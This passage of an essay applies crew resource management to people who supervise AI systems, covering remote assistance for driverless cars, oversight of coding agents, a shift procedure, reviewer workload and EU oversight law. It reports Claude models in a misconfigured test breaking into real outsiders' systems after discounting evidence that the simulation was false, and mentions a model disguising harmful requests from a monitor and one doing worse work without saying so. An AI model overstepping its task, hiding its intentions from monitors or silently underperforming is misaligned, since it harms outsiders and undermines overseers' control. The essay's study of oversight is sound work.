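*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines cases in which the humans supplied the false information. Anthropic was testing the hacking abilities of its Claude models, whose instructions said they were working in a simulation. But a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet, and in four incidents the models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders.

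The models had received a false briefing and came across evidence that it was false. Anthropic found that they discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly, and it judged the behaviour misaligned. The incidents are almost the reverse of OpenAI's case, because the Claude models worked too hard at the assigned goal and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal this.

Under CRM, the people who gave the briefing would share the blame. The briefing could have included a condition for stopping, such as "If anything suggests that a target is real, stop and ask." The testers could also have listed "the simulation may be connected to the internet" as a threat and checked the connection before they started.

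Under CRM, the crew member should also speak up. A first officer who sees another aircraft on a runway that the captain has described as empty should say so. The models had an excuse, because developers test them constantly and the statement "this is a simulation" is usually true. Pilots have the same excuse when they ignore a warning system that has often been wrong. The remedy is to compare the consequences of the two possible mistakes. Stopping to ask during a real simulation would have delayed the test a little, while carrying on outside one harmed people who had not agreed to take part.

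Anthropic's account does not show that a better briefing would have prevented the break-ins. A model that discounts evidence might also discount a stopping rule, so the testers would still have needed to block the connection.

### Whether to call it a teammate

Supporters of the teammate idea think the word "tool" no longer describes what these systems do. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, argue that as AI advances, machines must act as effective teammates rather than tools. Unlike a hammer, a system that chooses its own route needs a briefing, and it may notice a problem that the crew has missed. Neogi and colleagues add that people tend to cooperate socially with a machine that seems to act independently, adapt and learn. If people will do so anyway, it may be better to design systems with that cooperation in mind.

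The evidence for this position comes mostly from laboratories. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, most of which were done in a lab and have limited relevance to real operations. The experiments also tend to compare machines with people, or one kind of machine with another. They rarely test whether the same system is safer when its users think of it as a teammate or as a tool, which is the point in dispute.

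Critics object first that the word confuses responsibility. A first officer can lose a licence, explain a decision to investigators and refuse an order on the record. An AI system can't answer for an accident in any of these ways, so a person remains responsible. Neogi and colleagues describe the resulting mismatch, in which a machine has the authority to act but a human is responsible for the outcome. The human then has the extra work of monitoring the machine, and sometimes can't act usefully on what they see. For example, it is unclear whether a pilot could recover if the system that controls the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft failed completely.

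Their second objection is about trust. People extend good faith to a colleague because of shared training and a shared interest in getting home. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases show that an AI system may not deserve it. In the drone experiment on beliefs, people liked their partner more and felt less burdened when they believed it was a computer, although their teams did worse. The experiment shows that a label can change how people behave towards identical partners, but it compared a "computer" with a human, so it doesn't show that the word "teammate" would have the same effect.

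The dispute matters in practice when a company wants to replace someone with an AI system. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* reports warnings from computer scientists and human factors experts against removing one pilot and forcing an AI into the role. Neogi and colleagues note that a single pilot with advanced automation loses the benefits of a second pilot and of today's CRM. Calling the machine a "teammate" makes this loss easy to overlook if the word means that it counts towards the minimum crew.

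Shively and colleagues still keep the human in command and ultimately responsible, so the two sides disagree less than their terms suggest. A crew can brief an AI system, ask for its objections and agree on who does what without assuming, as it would of a colleague, that the system acts in good faith. On present evidence, it seems safer to work with the system in this way and treat it as a supervised tool in the two most important respects: a named person is responsible for what it does, and someone checks its reports against a source it does not control.

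## Organising the people who supervise AI systems

A captain who flies with an AI assistant works with it in the cockpit for a whole flight, but people who supervise AI systems may deal with each one for only a few seconds, from another city or in the middle of other work. Helping driverless cars and overseeing software agents are two such jobs that are now common enough to describe in detail.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

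A driverless car that can't make sense of a road closure can ask a remote assistant for help. The assistant sits in an operations centre, looks at the scene through the car's cameras and gives advice. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they organise this work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and most of the others said that their assistants make suggestions and the vehicle's software decides whether to follow them. Tesla gives its assistants the most power, allowing them to drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

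According to Waymo's letter, each request from a car goes to an assistant who is free and certified to handle that type of question. Assistants return to the pool after answering and do not watch particular cars. The exchange usually takes seconds, and most of the time the car resolves its question before the answer arrives. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any moment for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars.

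The assistant's answer can still matter a great deal. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt. These are preliminary findings from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

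The car had already done the right thing, but one word from one person, the remote assistant, reversed it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reasonably treats the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice. It also raises the question of whether the assistant held a US driving licence. The lack of one probably doesn't explain the incident, because the assistant was in Michigan and, by the office's own account, the Waymo assistants without US licences work overseas.

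Applying CRM could mean changing the car's question to "What are the bus's lights and stop arms doing?", so that the assistant has to look before answering. A working agreement could also require two assistants to agree separately before a car passes a bus it has stopped for. Either assistant could keep the car waiting, because a needless wait delays it by only a minute, while a wrong "No" could kill a child.

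Assistants also deal with the aftermath of crashes. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### Software agents

The supervisor of a coding agent is often the developer who gave it the task. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they supervised agents in four ways:

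- They set limits in advance, for instance by putting some directories out of bounds.
- They worked out a plan with the agent before it started.
- They monitored the agent as it worked.
- They reviewed the results afterwards.

Monitoring seems to be the hardest of these to keep up. Several practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped or gave up on reading the reasoning an agent displays because there was too much of it. One said that following it closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

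Developers also approve fewer steps one by one as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from Anthropic on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

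Approving every step may not have protected them much anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked with the agent and approved or refused its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, with a rate of about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

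An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so having a person check after the classifier would have added very little. Here too, the two checkers tended to miss the same errors.

Anthropic used this study to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no stake in the code they were working on, and developers protecting their own work may do better. But there are signs of the same habit in ordinary use, where people approve 97 percent of permission requests. They reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people seem to think harder about a plan than about a command that comes late in a long series.

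| | Driverless cars | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches | Trained assistants in an operations centre | Often the developer who set the task |
| What they see | Camera views, the car's question and sometimes its intended path | The plan, the proposed command, the changed files and some of the agent's reasoning |
| How long they have | Usually seconds, though a stopped car can often wait | As long as they like if the agent waits for approval, and almost no time if it doesn't |
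| What they may stop | They can refuse a proposed path, and at some companies direct the car to stop | They can refuse a command or interrupt the agent |

In both settings, one person makes most decisions alone. To get the benefits of a crew, a company must therefore first create one by putting supervisors on the same shift with shared responsibility.

### A shift procedure

There appear to be no published trials of CRM-style training for people who supervise AI systems. *ParallelPilot* (2026), which tested an interface for developers who run several coding agents at once, calls it an open question whether training based on human management practices improves supervision. A team that adopts the procedure below would rely mostly on analogy with aviation and medicine.

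Imagine three engineers, a lead and two reviewers, who supervise a company's software agents for eight hours.

1. Briefing. The lead goes through which agents are running, what has changed since yesterday and what the agents must not touch. The team agrees on conditions for stopping, such as any attempt to delete customer data. If the company installed a new version of the model overnight, the lead mentions this first. The only evidence from AI supervision is indirect: Anthropic's users reject far more plans than commands, which suggests that people give more thought to a decision made before the work starts.

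2. Named roles. One reviewer handles the agents' requests. The other samples finished work and looks for patterns across agents, such as several of them failing in the same way. The lead watches the reviewers' workload and takes over during breaks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a similar division in air traffic control, where controllers handle their own sectors and supervisors watch the automated tools and the controllers' workload across several. This shows that the arrangement is practical, but not that it catches more errors. The best support for giving each person a separate task comes from the laboratory, where people who shared a monitoring job did less of it.

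3. Authority to stop. Any of the three can pause an agent without asking, but only the lead can restart it. In air traffic control, both controllers and supervisors can override an AI system's recommendations or disable a system that malfunctions. Before giving people a stop button, the company has to make sure that stopping is safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and a car that stops in a fast lane is a hazard. Waymo has a tool for that case, with which a specially trained assistant can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. By February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. No study shows whether authority at every rank makes AI supervisors stop systems sooner.

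4. Graded assertion. A reviewer who disagrees with the lead might say, "I'm worried about agent six. It has asked for the payroll password twice, and its task doesn't need it. I think we should stop it. Do you agree?" If the lead waves this away, the reviewer pauses the agent. The case for this step is an analogy, though a close one, because both people are human and one outranks the other. Reviewers don't need graded assertion with the agent itself. They can simply refuse its request, and a long argument gives a fluent system more chances to talk them round.

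5. Handover. The outgoing team follows the I-PASS format, starting with the agent that worries it most. All the evidence for this format comes from hospitals. It should help most where an agent's task outlasts the shift. A remote assistant who answers each question in seconds has less to pass on, perhaps only a flooded road or a fault that keeps recurring. Waymo's shifts overlap by an hour, which leaves time for a handover.

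6. Blame-free reporting. Team members report their own mistakes, near misses and anything odd that an agent did, and the company doesn't punish honest errors. The evidence is again an analogy, and companies already differ in how they treat mistakes.

7. Debriefing. In the last ten minutes the team discusses one decision that went badly or nearly did, and writes down anything the next briefing should include. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies a well-known model of supervisory control to coding agents. In this model a supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns, and what they learn feeds into the next plan. Debriefing is the learning stage. It improves performance in other fields, but there is no direct evidence for it in AI supervision.

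### How companies treat mistakes

Aurora told Markey that it strictly prohibits retaliation against staff who report fatigue or a safety concern. If an assistant makes an error, the company investigates how it happened and may change its tools. May Mobility, another of the seven, turns badly handled sessions into simulations for training and counsels the assistant individually. It dismisses people whose errors persist or are serious enough.

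Waymo "imposes instant decertification for mistakes", and the assistant has to retrain before returning to live work. Retraining after a dangerous mistake is sensible, and a pilot would expect it too, but the threat of decertification gives assistants a good reason not to mention mistakes that nobody else noticed. Waymo logs every interaction and audits them regularly, so it depends less on people reporting their own mistakes than an airline did in 1980. However, a log won't show that an assistant nearly pressed the wrong button, or had stopped reading the questions properly by the end of a night shift.

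Paying people for an accident-free record can also encourage them not to report accidents, as Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025).

Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry (2026), in *The Role of Safety Management Systems*, add that staff may not report strange behaviour by an AI system because it looks like a technical fault rather than a safety matter. They want aviation companies to encourage these reports and track measures such as how often people override the system. A falling override rate could mean that the system has improved or that people have stopped checking, so a company would need to review some of the decisions to find out which. They did not test their proposal.

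### Whether the team has enough time

Three people on an eight-hour shift have 24 person-hours between them. If their agents produce 600 flagged actions in a shift and each takes two minutes to review, the reviews take 20 person-hours. That leaves four person-hours, or 80 minutes per person, for everything else.

May Mobility gives each assistant a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus half an hour for lunch, a total of 80 minutes per shift. The same schedule would use up all of our team's spare time. If each person also spends half an hour on the briefing, handover and debriefing, the team has 18.5 hours left for reviews, enough for 555 flags. A second, separate review of the riskiest tenth would leave time for about 500 flags.

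If the number of flags doubles to 1,200, the team has 72 seconds for each, with no time left for briefings or breaks. The team will probably keep up by checking less, and the figures may look fine because every flag still gets an answer.

| Flags per shift | Hours needed at two minutes each | Hours left out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16.7 | 7.3 |
| 600 | 20 | 4 |
| 720 | 24 | 0 |
| 1,200 | 40 | −16 |

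Average workloads also don't show how busy the worst hours are. Three people can review 90 flags an hour. If a faulty agent helps to produce 150 in one hour, the team ends the hour 60 flags behind, which is 40 minutes of work for all three. The safest response is to pause some of the agents until the team has caught up. Zoox does something similar with its driverless taxis. It monitors how busy its assistants are, and if they have too much work it can call in more staff, pass work to another centre or reduce the number of cars available.

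Outsiders can't do this calculation for any of the seven vehicle companies, because none of them would tell Markey how often its vehicles request help. His office also found that no federal standards govern remote assistance.

Companies can reduce the load by automating the first review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example from inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions by coding agents, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. The other 720 would have interrupted a person, and at two minutes each they would have taken our team's entire 24 hours. Instead, a separate AI agent reviewed them and rejected seven. In four of those cases the coding agent found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped and asked the user, which would take six minutes in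 total at the same rate.

This saves a lot of time, but the reviewing agent is not a complete replacement. In tests with invented cases, it stopped about 90 percent of actions that overstepped an agent's task. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it never sees what happens inside the sandbox, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

Automation also changes the work that remains. Banks described a call centre that automated its easy calls, which left staff with only difficult ones and made them more stressed. A supervisor who gets three questions a day, all hard, may also be out of practice.

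### What team training cannot fix

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that human oversight works when the system preserves situation awareness, predictability, time to intervene and a manageable workload. CRM can help a team maintain situation awareness and share out its work. Predictability, time to intervene and the total workload depend mostly on how engineers design the system and how many people the company employs. A better briefing cannot give people a means of intervening that the system lacks. At the National Academies workshop, Missy Cummings of George Mason University described a case in which people could oversee driverless vehicles but could not intervene to prevent a crash.

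People also have little reason to check a system that is nearly always right. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as an AI system becomes more reliable. A company may then rationally skip the checks and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert.

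A simplified model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an employer can't see whether a reviewer really checks an output, only whether it later causes trouble. The employer pays a bonus *B* for every output that causes none. Checking takes effort that the reviewer values at *c*, and a share *p* of outputs are bad. Assume for simplicity that a reviewer who checks always catches the bad ones. That reviewer earns *B* − *c* per output, while one who approves everything unread earns *B*(1 − *p*) on average. Checking is worth the effort only if

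*B* ≥ *c*/*p*

If checking an output takes a dollar's worth of effort and one output in 20 is bad, the bonus has to be at least $20. If one in 1,000 is bad, the bonus has to be at least $1,000 for every output, which no company would pay.

The employer could plant harmless test errors among the real outputs. If one output in 100 contained a planted error, the share of bad outputs would rise from 0.1 to 1.1 percent, and the minimum bonus would fall from $1,000 to about $91. The employer could also see directly who is checking, much as Anthropic's researchers did with their dangerous command. Planted errors take up some of the reviewers' time, and they have to look like real errors or reviewers will learn to spot only the tests.

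Pride and conscience also motivate people to check things, and the model leaves them out. But pilots have another incentive that AI supervisors lack, because they are on board the plane. David Bates of Harvard University told the National Academies workshop he was concerned that people would oversee AI less closely as it became more accurate.

Commercial pressure has the same effect. Waymo judges its assistants on handling time as well as correctness, and Motional judges its assistants on how long they take to connect and resolve a request. These measures make sense because a passenger is waiting, but an assistant who stops to ask a colleague about a school bus will look slower than one who doesn't. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated approvals submit about 25 percent more code changes than others. The more productive teams may have adopted the approvals first. Even so,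 a manager who wants people to review each step will have to justify a possible loss of output. Training probably won't help supervisors of AI much if their employers punish delays, just as it won't help a first officer much if the airline punishes late arrivals.

Supervisors may also have less to go on in future if AI systems do more of their reasoning without displaying it.

### The European Union's oversight duties

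The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and border control. Under Article 14, the company that provides such a system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
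- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 adds that organisations using the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate verification fits the evidence that two people check better when neither knows the other's answer.

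The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for the first group and August 2028 for the second. A company planning around the later dates should confirm that they are in force for its kind of system.

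What counts as effective oversight is less clear. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that laws and standards fail to distinguish control from oversight. In their terms, control operates before or during the system's work and prevents failures, while oversight mostly involves setting policy or reviewing what has happened, so that people can correct failures and learn from them. They warn that a person whose job is to approve a decision the computer has already made provides only a "veneer of human oversight".

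Anthropic's testers had the authority to refuse any command and an easy way to do it, yet 86 percent approved the dangerous one. CRM could help fill this gap in the law, because it specifies what overseers do during a shift as well as what they are able to do. A regulator could ask to see the briefing, the conditions for stopping and the results of planted tests.

### Outside evaluators as a channel for dissent

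A supervisor who has gone through every step of graded assertion may still face a manager who wants the system running. Airline pilots can take a concern outside the company, such as to a regulator or a confidential reporting scheme. AI companies have recently begun letting outsiders work inside them, which might serve a similar purpose.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other organisations. Their assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential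 information and ask them to delay publication.

An embedded evaluator has no promotion to lose by disagreeing with the company's managers, which removes one of the main reasons junior staff stay silent. Evaluators who spend months in a company may also hear about problems that a visitor would miss. But they still depend on the company for access, and they may grow sympathetic to the people they work with every day.

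These arrangements also don't replace anyone on the shift, because an evaluator who publishes reports isn't there to stop an agent as it acts. They would be more useful to supervision teams if every member were allowed to take unresolved concerns to the evaluators and were protected from retaliation for doing so. The arrangements are too new for anyone to know whether they change what companies do.

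### Which CRM practices transfer

Remote assistance, where staff have fixed roles and train on simulations, already has some of the conditions that helped CRM spread to other industries. Developers who supervise their own agents have fewer of them. The verdicts in this table are judgements based mainly on evidence from human crews.

| CRM practice | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing, with conditions for stopping | Carries over | Supervisors start a shift knowing different things, as pilots do |
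| Graded assertion between colleagues | Carries over | Both people are human, and rank can still keep the junior one quiet |
| Structured handover | Carries over | One person passes information to another, as in a hospital |
| Debriefing | Carries over | Teams still need to learn from surprises, and logs give them an exact record |
| A named monitor | Needs change | One person can't watch hundreds of systems, so the role must specify which ones and which warning signs |
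| Authority to stop at every rank | Needs change | Engineers first have to make stopping safe, and fast enough to prevent harm |
| Closed-loop communication with the AI system | Needs change | A system can repeat an instruction correctly and not carry it out, so people must check the result |
| A second person's check | Needs change | It has to be separate, and there is only time for it on the riskiest actions |
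| Blame-free reporting | Needs change | Logs already reveal many mistakes, so the policy must cover those as well as the ones people report |
| Graded assertion towards the AI system | Lacks a basis | The system has no rank, and a supervisor can refuse its request at once |
| Encouraging the AI system to speak up by making it feel safe | Lacks a basis | There is no good evidence that fear is what keeps a system from giving a warning |
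| Good faith based on shared danger | Lacks a basis | The system is not at risk in a crash, and at least one model has done worse work without saying so |
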